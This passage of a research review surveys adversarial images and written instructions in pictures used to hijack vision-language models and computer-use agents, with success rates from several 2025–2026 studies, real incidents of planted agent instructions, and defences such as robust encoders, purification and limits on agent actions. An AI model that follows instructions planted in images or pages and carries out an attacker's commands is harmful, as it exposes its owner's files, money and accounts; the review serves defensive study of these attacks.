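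In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) test several defences, including a detector based on LLaVA-1.5 that looks for planted instructions which might mislead another AI system. They did not attack the detector with optimised pixels, so it is unclear how easily such a filter would fail in practice.

### What a stranger's image has to get past

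Carlini and colleagues expect a third party who plants an image for someone else's assistant to face stricter constraints than a user who wants a jailbreak. For an optimised image, four conditions all have to hold:

- The attacker knows which model the assistant runs and has its weights, or those of a very similar model.
- The image still works after the website and the assistant's software have resized and compressed it.
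- The assistant reads pictures that strangers can supply.
- Software acts on what the model writes before a person checks it.

An attacker may be able to guess which model an assistant uses, because open-source assistants often come with a recommended model and many people will keep the default. The attacker also needs to know how the assistant prepares the picture and what wording it accepts as a command, but can read both in the code if the assistant is open source.

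The third and fourth conditions depend on the person who deploys the model. A shopping assistant meets both because sellers upload the product pictures and the assistant has access to a stored payment card. LLaVA meets neither when it answers questions about its owner's holiday photos.

### A wallpaper and a social media post

An agent is a program that gives a model a task, shows it the screen, and carries out the clicks or commands it writes. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent that controls a Windows computer. The agent used the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision and ran in a test environment from Microsoft.

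The researchers placed the altered image, which took up about a seventh of the screen, either in the middle of the desktop wallpaper or in a post on the social network Bluesky. The goal was to make the model write a short program that either exhausted the computer's memory or opened a website the attacker had chosen. An attack counted as successful only if the model's output matched the intended program exactly.

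Before the model sees the screen, a separate program draws numbered boxes around the buttons and lists them as text. The attacker can't compute a gradient through this program, so the researchers chose an area without boxes and checked that the altered image didn't create any. They also included screenshot resizing in the optimisation and rounded the pixels to whole numbers after each step.

An image optimised for one task and one screenshot worked every time in that situation but never on a different screenshot. Images optimised over 12 tasks and 12 screenshots worked on every combination of unfamiliar task and screenshot when the model always chose its most probable token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities.

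Success was lower when the agent came across the image in the middle of a task. The researchers asked it to summarize the latest posts on Bluesky, so it first had to open a browser and find the site. On unfamiliar screenshots, the images then worked 42% or 67% of the time, depending on the program they were meant to produce.

An attacker needed to know the model. One image, optimised on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision together, worked on all three more than 90% of the time but failed on a fourth version. The researchers inserted the images into the screenshots themselves, so these tests didn't show whether an image would survive Bluesky's own processing.

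### A patch on a web page

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the attack's effect on the computer itself. They put optimised patches on web pages they controlled and had five open agents visit the pages during harmless tasks. The patches aimed to achieve 15 goals, such as making an agent copy a private file, change a setting or stop a service. Combining these goals with two pages and four harmless tasks gave 120 runs per agent and 600 in total.

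The model produced the target text in 84.5% of runs. In 47.0%, the agent's software recognised the text as a valid action, and in 20.3% the file, setting or service actually changed. How often the text led to a real change differed widely between agents. With one based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, the change happened in 55.8% of runs. Another, UI-TARS-1.5, wrote the target text every time but never caused the change. If success had been measured only by the model's text, UI-TARS-1.5 would have ranked as the most dangerous of the five.

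In one successful run, the agent carried out the attacker's command and then went back to its original task. The owner of such an agent would see the job completed and might have no reason to look further.

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. All the harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, a window for typing commands, so the attacker's command was less of a departure than it would be during web browsing. The patch also had to be placed precisely, producing the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions. A different window size could be enough to make the attack fail.

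### A product picture

The attack in Han, Li and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, works much better when pages change. The attacker controls one product or profile picture and wants the agent to choose that item. The attack altered only that picture, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The tests covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site, using four agent set-ups and six models, including LLaVA-1.5-13B.

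An agent of this kind labels the items on the page and asks the model which to click. An item labelled 3 today may be labelled 7 tomorrow and appear next to different competitors, so an attacker's image that always produces "click 3" will often select the wrong item. To account for this, the researchers repeatedly rearranged the page while optimising the image and updated the target label each time.

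They also traced the agent's code to find which words of the model's reply it used. The agent might discard a long explanation and keep only the label and the word "click". Optimising only the words the agent used cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The researchers included only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item before the attack, so every success meant that the attack had changed the agent's decision. Against an agent that used LLaVA-1.5, the attack changed the choice in 88.4% of tasks, and in 85.4% the agent went on to complete the purchase, booking or other selection. Rearranging the items on the page lowered the success rate by at most about 8 percentage points in any category of website, and JPEG compression, a common way of shrinking image files, lowered it to 75.2%.

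An image optimised on one model worked on closely related models 81% to 94% of the time and on unrelated models 5% to 24% of the time. The exact model version mattered less here than in the test by Aichberger and colleagues. This may be because the attacks had different goals, since making an item look like the best choice is closer to making a model describe an image falsely than to forcing it to write a particular sentence.

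The table compares these tests with the original experiments on LLaVA-LLaMA-2.

| Study | Attacker had the weights | Resizing and compression | Stranger's image | Real action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Simulated with patches | No, text only |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Yes | Resizing only | Wallpaper or post | Program text, matched exactly |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | Yes | Display in a real browser | Patch at a fixed position | Yes, in 20.3% of runs |
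| Han and colleagues | Yes, or a close relative's | Browser display, with JPEG tested separately | Product or profile picture | Yes, in 91.9% of tasks |

The product-picture test comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and its attacker needs only a seller's account. But the researchers replaced the picture in their own browser instead of uploading it, so no website could reject or alter it. The attacker also knew the model from the start in all four studies, none of which measured how often a real attacker would guess it correctly.

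### Incidents outside the laboratory

A limited search of published reports found no attacks using optimised images outside the laboratory. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the altered picture looks ordinary, the agent may finish its task as usual, and an investigator would have to keep the image and test it on the right model to identify the cause.

Attackers target AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The emails contained hidden text with instructions for the assistant.

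In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a file planted in a customer's downloads folder, with instructions for an AI coding agent to install a known malicious package (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Forever Security stopped the agent before any of the code ran but couldn't determine how the file had got there.

Both cases show that someone considers assistants worth attacking. They also suggest that optimised images might be rare because an attacker who can get the assistant to read their text doesn't need to compute gradients.

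### Instructions that anyone can read

A photograph or screenshot can also contain written instructions, which a vision-language model can read and may follow as if its user had typed them. An attacker can add the text with a drawing program and doesn't need access to the model's weights.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes how academic researchers put instructions in an image file and mentioned the image in a text file that coding agents read. An agent followed the instructions during a later task. A person reviewing the proposed code could easily have skipped the image.

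Written words also survive processing better than optimised pixels. *QuISE* (2026) tested two open models on 600 pairs of pictures and questions, with misleading words added to the pictures. Its experiments varied the words' appearance, for example by blurring, rotating or shrinking them, and separately varied their meaning. The meaning was the main cause of the models' wrong answers. Resizing can even help the attacker. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work on instructions that become visible only after software shrinks the picture.

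Instructions written in an image work better on some models than on others. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compared them with the same kind of attack in plain text. Plain text was about five times as effective on GPT-4o and twice as effective on Claude, but the two worked about equally well on Qwen3-VL and Mistral. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, Cisco, 2026) found that success depends on whether the model can read the words and whether it refuses to follow them.

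The most successful attacks use messages that don't look like attacks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues showed web agents pop-ups such as a notice that the user's session had expired, with a button that led to a page the attacker controlled. Another language model rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, based on how the defence in place reacted. Although every set-up included a defence, the agents completed the attacker's goal, such as entering login details or downloading a file, in about 92% of cases on average. Pop-ups that worked on one agent also worked on others without changes.

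Han and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their tests, injected text changed the agent's choice only 5% to 10% of the time, far less often than the optimised picture did. But they used one fixed, commanding message in an item's description, while the pop-ups were plausible and adapted to each defence. The tasks and agents also differed, so the percentages don't show which method is stronger when attackers put equal effort into both.

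Readable instructions in an image probably matter more at present than optimised pixels. They don't require the attacker to know the model, they work on closed products, and similar text-only instructions have been used in real attacks. Optimised pixels are more useful when a person will look at the image and would notice a written command, as with a product photograph the attacker controls.

The two methods can also be combined. Balakrishnan and Mendapara started with an image of written instructions and made small pixel changes that brought it closer to the meaning of its text, as measured by four public embedding models. These models helped the attack even though Balakrishnan and Mendapara had no access to the model they were testing.

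### The case against open release, and the case for it

Open release helps attackers who want precise control over a model's output through an image, because such attacks rarely work on a model unrelated to the one the attacker has. If a company runs its assistant on an open model, strangers can develop and test an attack privately on their own copy, and the company's customers bear much of the risk.

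Publishing research can add to this risk. Han and colleagues released their attack code, so an attacker doesn't have to write it. They warned the developers of one of the agents before publication, but that warning can't reach everyone who has installed the agent.

One argument for openness is that it lets researchers measure weaknesses that would exist anyway. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues wanted to test whether images could defeat the safety training of the most advanced models, but they had no access to the closed models, so they studied open ones with a similar design. All the agent tests in the table also needed the weights. Han and colleagues argue that hiding such results would leave agents "exposed to silent exploitation", because developers currently assume that a model's view of the page is reliable.

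Keeping a model's weights secret would also prevent only some of the attacks. Attackers can use public encoders to craft pictures that many closed products misdescribe, and they don't need any weights to put written instructions in an image. A company that chose a closed model for its shopping assistant would still have to limit what the assistant could buy without asking.

So far, the benefits of openness for research are easier to document than the harm from optimised images. Aichberger and colleagues warn that this could change if agents had hundreds of millions of users, as chatbots do. An attack that succeeded once in a million times would then still compromise hundreds of computers. An image optimised on an open model would put fewer computers at risk, because it would threaten only agents that run that model or a close relative. That number would grow quickly if one open model became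 the default on many people's computers, since an attacker could then prepare a single image for all of them.

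## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most effective defence tested on LLaVA is to replace CLIP with an encoder trained on adversarial images from the start. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a strong attack at 8/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5's average score on questions about images from 54.5% to zero. With the replacement encoder, the same attack reduced the score from 51.9% to 25.9%. The encoder protects against small changes to a picture, but it can't stop someone who can submit any picture. An assistant that reads strangers' images therefore also needs limits on what it can do.

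### Noise and compression

The defences that need the least computation alter the picture before CLIP processes it, which is meant to damage the attacker's pattern more than the content. Bailey and colleagues tested two on images optimised to make LLaVA write one fixed sentence. The first added a random amount, between zero and a chosen maximum, to each colour value. The second saved the picture as a JPEG at various quality settings, which discards fine detail.

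The large patches trained to work in any position survived both heavy noise and strong compression. They contained recognisable objects and legible words, which people can also read through noise. Among the images with a limit on how much each pixel could change, those allowed larger changes withstood noise better. Noise therefore helps most against the faintest changes, which a person is also least likely to notice.

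Bailey and colleagues call these tests preliminary. They used a small set of prompts and hadn't optimised the images to withstand noise or compression. An attacker can include such processing in the optimisation, as Aichberger and colleagues did with screenshot resizing. JPEG compression also did little to protect the web agents that Han and colleagues attacked with product pictures.

Noise worked better as a defence in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, where the attack was designed only to make LLaVA-1.5's answers worse. Random noise raised the model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and barely affected answers about ordinary pictures. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between CLIP's outputs for the original and attacked pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so the noise was undoing part of the attack before it reached the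 language model.

### Purifying the image

A more elaborate defence, DiffPure, adds noise and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. With x for the picture and η for random noise, the noisy version is

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η.

At a noise setting of √(1 − α) = 0.5, the picture keeps 87% of its strength. At 0.75 it keeps 66%, so the noise is stronger than the picture. The generative model then produces a clean picture that resembles its training images, ideally with the original content and without the attacker's pattern.

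Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure on MiniGPT-4, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 to remove the noise. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were toxic. With an unaltered image, it was 34.8%.

| Adversarial image | Not purified | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
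| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

The middle setting brought every image close to the unattacked rate. The other two worked well on the image with no limit but barely helped against the faintest one. Each row appears to rest on a single adversarial image, so the pattern may be partly due to chance. Even so, a developer has to choose one setting in advance and can't count on getting the best figure in each row.

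*Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) tested the same defence on LLaVA with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. At 128/255, purification reduced the share of replies with a toxic attribute from 62% to between 33% and 35%. At 16/255, the share fell only from 43% to 38%. With 100 prompts, that smaller drop could be due to chance.

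They also tested JailGuard, which makes several altered copies of an input and compares the model's replies. Large differences between the replies suggest an attack. JailGuard reduced the rate at 128/255 to 41%, but it has to run the model several times for every request. It also depends on the model refusing at least some of the copies.

Purification requires running a second large model on every picture, and redrawing a photograph can change small details such as printed words. Qi and colleagues measured only toxicity, not how much purification worsens ordinary answers. All these filters work only if someone other than the attacker runs the model, because a user with a private copy can turn them off.

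### Why a new encoder can fit an old model

LLaVA's developers kept CLIP frozen, so the connector and language model learned to work with one fixed encoder. If a new encoder produces nearly the same vectors for ordinary pictures, the connector turns them into nearly the same visual tokens, and the rest of the model needs no retraining.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained an encoder to meet this condition. With φ for the new encoder, φ_orig for the original CLIP and z for an altered version of picture x, they minimised

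Loss(φ) = Σ (over pictures x) max (over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε) ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖².

For each training picture, ten steps of PGD search for the allowed alteration that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original CLIP's output for the clean picture. Training then adjusts the encoder to reduce that distance. The allowed alterations include no change at all, so a low loss also means the encoder's output for clean pictures has hardly changed.

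An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to classify altered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It worked less well inside LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues say this is because TeCoA protected only the distinctions between ImageNet's categories and used cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. LLaVA's connector is sensitive to length, so a vector with the right direction but the wrong length can still disrupt it.

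Training Robust CLIP requires no labels or captions. It took two passes over ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation OpenAI used to train the original CLIP.

### What Robust CLIP achieves in LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues trained one version of the encoder against image perturbations of up to 2/255 and another against perturbations of up to 4/255, then put each into LLaVA-1.5-7B. They attacked the whole model through the new encoder. Question scores are percentages.

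| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, no attack | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| Robust CLIP, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

The version trained at 4/255 is more robust, but its caption score on ordinary pictures is about 11% lower. Reading accuracy fell more. On TextVQA, which asks about words in photographs, accuracy without an attack dropped from 37.1% to 27.6%, a serious loss for an assistant that reads screenshots. An encoder trained to ignore small changes probably also loses some of the fine detail that distinguishes one letter from another. The model also became more likely to report objects that weren't there, and its score on a hallucination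 test fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

The defence worked much better against attackers who wanted the model to produce a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tested six target texts, including an email command like the one in Bailey and colleagues' leak attack, with 25 pictures for each. At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time with the original CLIP and never with the encoder trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Each image had to work with only one prompt, which is easier than making an image hijack.

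The new encoder also protected LLaVA against images made for the old one. Adversarial images optimised on OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder, reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. With the encoder trained at 4/255, the score on the same images was 108.8. Replacing CLIP therefore protects against images already in circulation, but Robust CLIP is also public, so an attacker can optimise new images against it.

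### Sim-CLIP+

Hossain and Imteaj trained their encoder, Sim-CLIP+, with a different loss. It compares the encoder's output for a clean picture, R_c, with its output for the altered picture, R_p, and minimises

Loss = −½ [cos(R_p, stop(R_c)) + cos(R_c, stop(R_p))].

The stop function makes the training software treat a value as constant, to prevent the encoder from learning to give the same output for every picture. The formula does not compare the encoder with the original CLIP, though training starts from CLIP's weights.

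This study includes tests of LLaVA with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. One attack used images optimised on MiniGPT-4 to obtain answers to harmful requests. It succeeded 28% of the time with ordinary CLIP, 18.3% with Robust CLIP and 15% with Sim-CLIP+. The test had only 25 requests, so the difference between the two robust encoders is weak evidence that Sim-CLIP+ is better.

A second attack, HADES, combines harmful pictures, written words and optimised pixels. Sim-CLIP+ lowered the success rate of HADES on requests about violence from 84% to 64.1%. The smaller effect is unsurprising, since a useful encoder has to let the language model read words in a picture.

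Some of the figures are doubtful. In the toxicity test at 16/255 with ordinary CLIP, 48% of replies counted as toxic but only 43% had any of the toxic attributes, so at least one figure must be wrong. Hossain and Imteaj also report that Sim-CLIP+ slightly improved LLaVA's answers about ordinary pictures. But *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* found that LLaVA-1.5 scored 106.8 for captions of ordinary pictures with the earlier Sim-CLIP encoder, compared with 121.3 with CLIP.

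### Training on adversarial images from the start

Robust CLIP has to stay close to a fragile encoder, which limits how robust it can become. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) removed this limit by training a new encoder from scratch. They kept CLIP's task of matching pictures with captions, but altered each picture during training to make the correct match harder to find.

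They then trained LLaVA with the new encoder. One version used LLaVA's ordinary instruction training. Another also altered the pictures in the instruction examples, so that the model had to learn the correct answer despite the attack. The second version in the table used a budget of 8/255 for this adversarial instruction training.

| LLaVA with | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, no attack | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
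|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP, trained at 4/255 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| New encoder, ordinary instruction training | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| New encoder, adversarial instruction training | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

With ordinary instruction training, the new encoder barely lowered scores on clean pictures and kept most of the caption score under attack at 4/255. Adversarial instruction training helped at 8/255 but lowered scores on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues used different random samples than Schlarmann and colleagues did, so the Robust CLIP figures in the two tables don't match exactly. The new encoder is also larger than LLaVA's usual one, and some of the gain may come from its size.

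*Investigating Adversarial Robustness*, from June 2026, removes that difference in size, since the robustly pretrained encoder in this table is the same size as CLIP ViT-L/14. It trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each of several encoders, in the usual two stages. The caption figures are averages over two collections and the question figures over four.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B with | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255, strong attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255, strong attack |
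|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| Robustly pretrained encoder | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial instruction training | 92.1 | 81.2 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 30.2 |

Robust pretraining accounts for most of the improvement. Adversarial instruction training added 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 on questions under the strong attack. It also reduced performance on ordinary pictures, possibly by more than the table suggests, because the study's separate caption scores average 88.8, not 92.1.

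Adversarial instruction training failed when the encoder was ordinary CLIP. The average caption score on unattacked images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strong attack stayed at about zero. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure and describe the result as a completely crashed model. If CLIP's output already fails to represent the attacked picture, the language model has little to learn from, and training on such examples seems to make it worse at using pictures.

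Adding a robust encoder alongside CLIP didn't work either. One robust encoder kept a caption score of 93.2 at 4/255 when used alone, but only 18.1 when combined with CLIP. The attacker could still reach the language model through the weaker encoder.

Wang and colleagues needed about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors to train their encoder. Adversarial instruction training then took about a day and a half on 32 graphics processors. A small team can skip the encoder training by downloading a finished encoder, as *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* did. But these encoders don't imitate CLIP's output, so the team has to train a new connector and adapt the language model, whereas Robust CLIP works with an existing copy of LLaVA.

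### Robust encoders and jailbreaks

Results for jailbreaks are less consistent, partly because the attacker can make much larger changes to the image. Schlarmann and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' method to attack LLaVA-1.5, testing it on 40 harmful requests. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, the number of requests the model complied with rose from 12 to 36 with CLIP and from 13 to 23 with Robust CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that the test may overestimate robustness, because jailbreak attacks were still improving.

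*Investigating Adversarial Robustness* used the same attack with about 1,200 text openings that invite toxic continuations. The table shows how many continuations had at least one toxic attribute.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B with | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| Robust CLIP | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Robustly pretrained encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
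| The same, with adversarial instruction training | 196 | 252 | 261 |

Robust CLIP did worse than the original CLIP encoder at a perturbation limit of 128/255. Hossain and Imteaj found the reverse on LLaVA with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, where Robust CLIP helped at 128/255 but not at 16/255. Neither pattern is reliable, because each result depends on how effective an attack image the search happened to find. The robustly pretrained encoder did consistently well, even at perturbation limits far above those used in its training.

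### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Developers need to test a defence against attackers who know how it works, because an attacker who discovers the defence will change the attack. Otherwise, the defence may pass the test only because the attackers are unfamiliar with it.

Suppose a developer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the picture to CLIP. A tiny change to a value usually has no effect after rounding, so the measured gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, take larger steps and check the result on the real system. Bailey and colleagues describe this problem, known as obfuscated gradients, as common in defences without a mathematical guarantee.

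Hossain and Imteaj list "effectively obfuscating gradients" among the benefits of their training, which should worry a developer more than reassure them. The jailbreak images they describe came from MiniGPT-4 or from LLaVA with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, and they don't report optimising new ones through Sim-CLIP+. Their results are therefore better evidence of resistance to existing images than to an attacker who has downloaded the new encoder.

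When a defence adds random noise to the image, a gradient computed for one noisy copy may not work for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many copies. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* found that noise still had a large benefit for ordinary CLIP against this kind of attack. The benefit didn't extend to an attacker who could adapt fully to the defence, and the paper recommends noise only where the attacker doesn't know exactly what the software will do to the image.

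A defence can look much weaker under a more thorough attack, even one that uses no new technique. The strong attack in the June 2026 study tries to steer the model away from each of several correct answers. It then attacks the pictures that withstood this again with more precise arithmetic, because rounding errors can distort small gradients. At 8/255, Robust CLIP scored 48.6 on the COCO captions under a simpler attack and 17.9 under the strong one. The robustly pretrained encoder's score fell from 81.0 to 53.1.

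*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* had reported that simple changes to the prompt, such as a warning that the picture might have been altered, made models more robust. Under the same stronger attack, these changes hardly helped LLaVA with ordinary CLIP.

Results also differ on how well Robust CLIP resists attacks that try to make the model output an exact sentence at 8/255. Wang and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time after 5,000 steps. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* ran 10,000 steps on its own retrained version of the encoder and found that most attacks succeeded. The two studies also used different targets and images, but a developer should plan for the worse result.

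At 16/255, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 65% of the time against Robust CLIP and 3.3% of the time against their own model with adversarial instruction training. The images it produced for their models appeared to contain visible parts of the target sentence, much as the moving patches did. When an encoder no longer responds to faint patterns, the attacker's best remaining option may be to write the message as readable text in the image.

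### What a guarantee covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's decision. This would stop the cycle of new attacks defeating new defences, but only for attacks within that limit.

Bailey and colleagues point to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, the answer can't change as long as the total change to the picture stays below

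R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The total change is the ℓ₂ distance.

If the noise is very heavy, with σ equal to half the full range of colours, and the winning class has a probability of 90%, the guarantee covers a distance of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 picture by just 1/255 moves it by √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5, and changing every value by 8/255 moves it by about 12. An attack may still fail at these distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

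Qi and colleagues point out that most certified defences are designed for models that choose from a fixed list of classes. They note that this makes the defences hard to apply to a model like LLaVA, which can give an enormous number of possible replies to an open question. A developer could still certify a narrower decision, such as whether a filter accepts a picture.

The larger difficulty is that a jailbreak image doesn't have to resemble anything. A guarantee for a photograph covers only images close to it, and a user can start a jailbreak from coloured static, far from every photograph the developer has checked. A guarantee for the jailbreak image itself would only prove that similar images also work as jailbreaks.

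The same limit applies to robust encoders, which are also trained on small changes, although in practice they often protect against somewhat larger ones. Neither approach covers a patch whose pixels can take any value, or a picture of a written instruction.

Bailey and colleagues expected that defending against even small changes to an image would take years to solve. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with tiny pictures in ten classes, the best accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose only from 65.88% to 70.69% between October 2020 and August 2023. Robust encoders for LLaVA have improved faster since then, but they started much lower and still lose much of their accuracy at 8/255.

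### Limiting what the assistant can do

A developer can also assume that an image will sometimes control the model's output, and design the rest of the system so that the output can do little harm. The developer can add safeguards where untrusted data enters the model and where software acts on its output.

A developer can treat every outside image as untrusted data by having one copy of the model read it without access to private messages or tools. That copy passes on only a restricted answer, such as a category from a fixed list. The leak attack on LLaVA-LLaMA-2 worked because the user's message and the attacker's image were in the same input, so keeping the message from the copy that reads the image prevents that copy from leaking it.

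This makes the assistant less useful, because it can't easily answer a question that needs both sources, such as whether a photographed invoice matches an order in the owner's email. If the developer instead lets the first copy pass free text to the copy that has the tools, that text can include the attacker's sentence.

The developer can restrict which actions the model's output triggers. The software might send email only to approved addresses, cap what the assistant can spend, or refuse commands that the current task doesn't need. These rules should be in ordinary code outside the model, where an image can't change them. The leak attack then fails even if the model writes a valid email command, because the attacker's address isn't on the list.

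Evidence for such limits is mostly indirect. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' tests, agents often wrote the attacker's text without causing the intended change to the computer. The software around a model can evidently stop an attack that has already succeeded against the model. But the researchers weren't testing restrictions as a defence, and some attacks may have failed because of mismatched formats that an attacker could correct.

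The software can ask the owner to confirm actions that are hard to undo. It should build the confirmation request from the command itself, showing the real recipient, amount and message. If the model writes the request, an attacker who controls the model's text can make a theft look like a routine reply.

Asking the owner to confirm an action should work well against the leak attack, because a stranger's address is easy to spot. It helps less against an altered product picture, because the owner asked the assistant to buy something and the confirmation shows a plausible item at a plausible price. It doesn't help against a false description of a photograph, which triggers no action to confirm.

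None of the encoder studies tested LLaVA in a working assistant, so they don't show how often asking for confirmation would stop an attack or how often owners would approve one by mistake. Frequent requests are likely to make people approve without reading. A developer would do better to allow harmless actions without asking and require confirmation only for payments, messages to new recipients and commands that change the computer.
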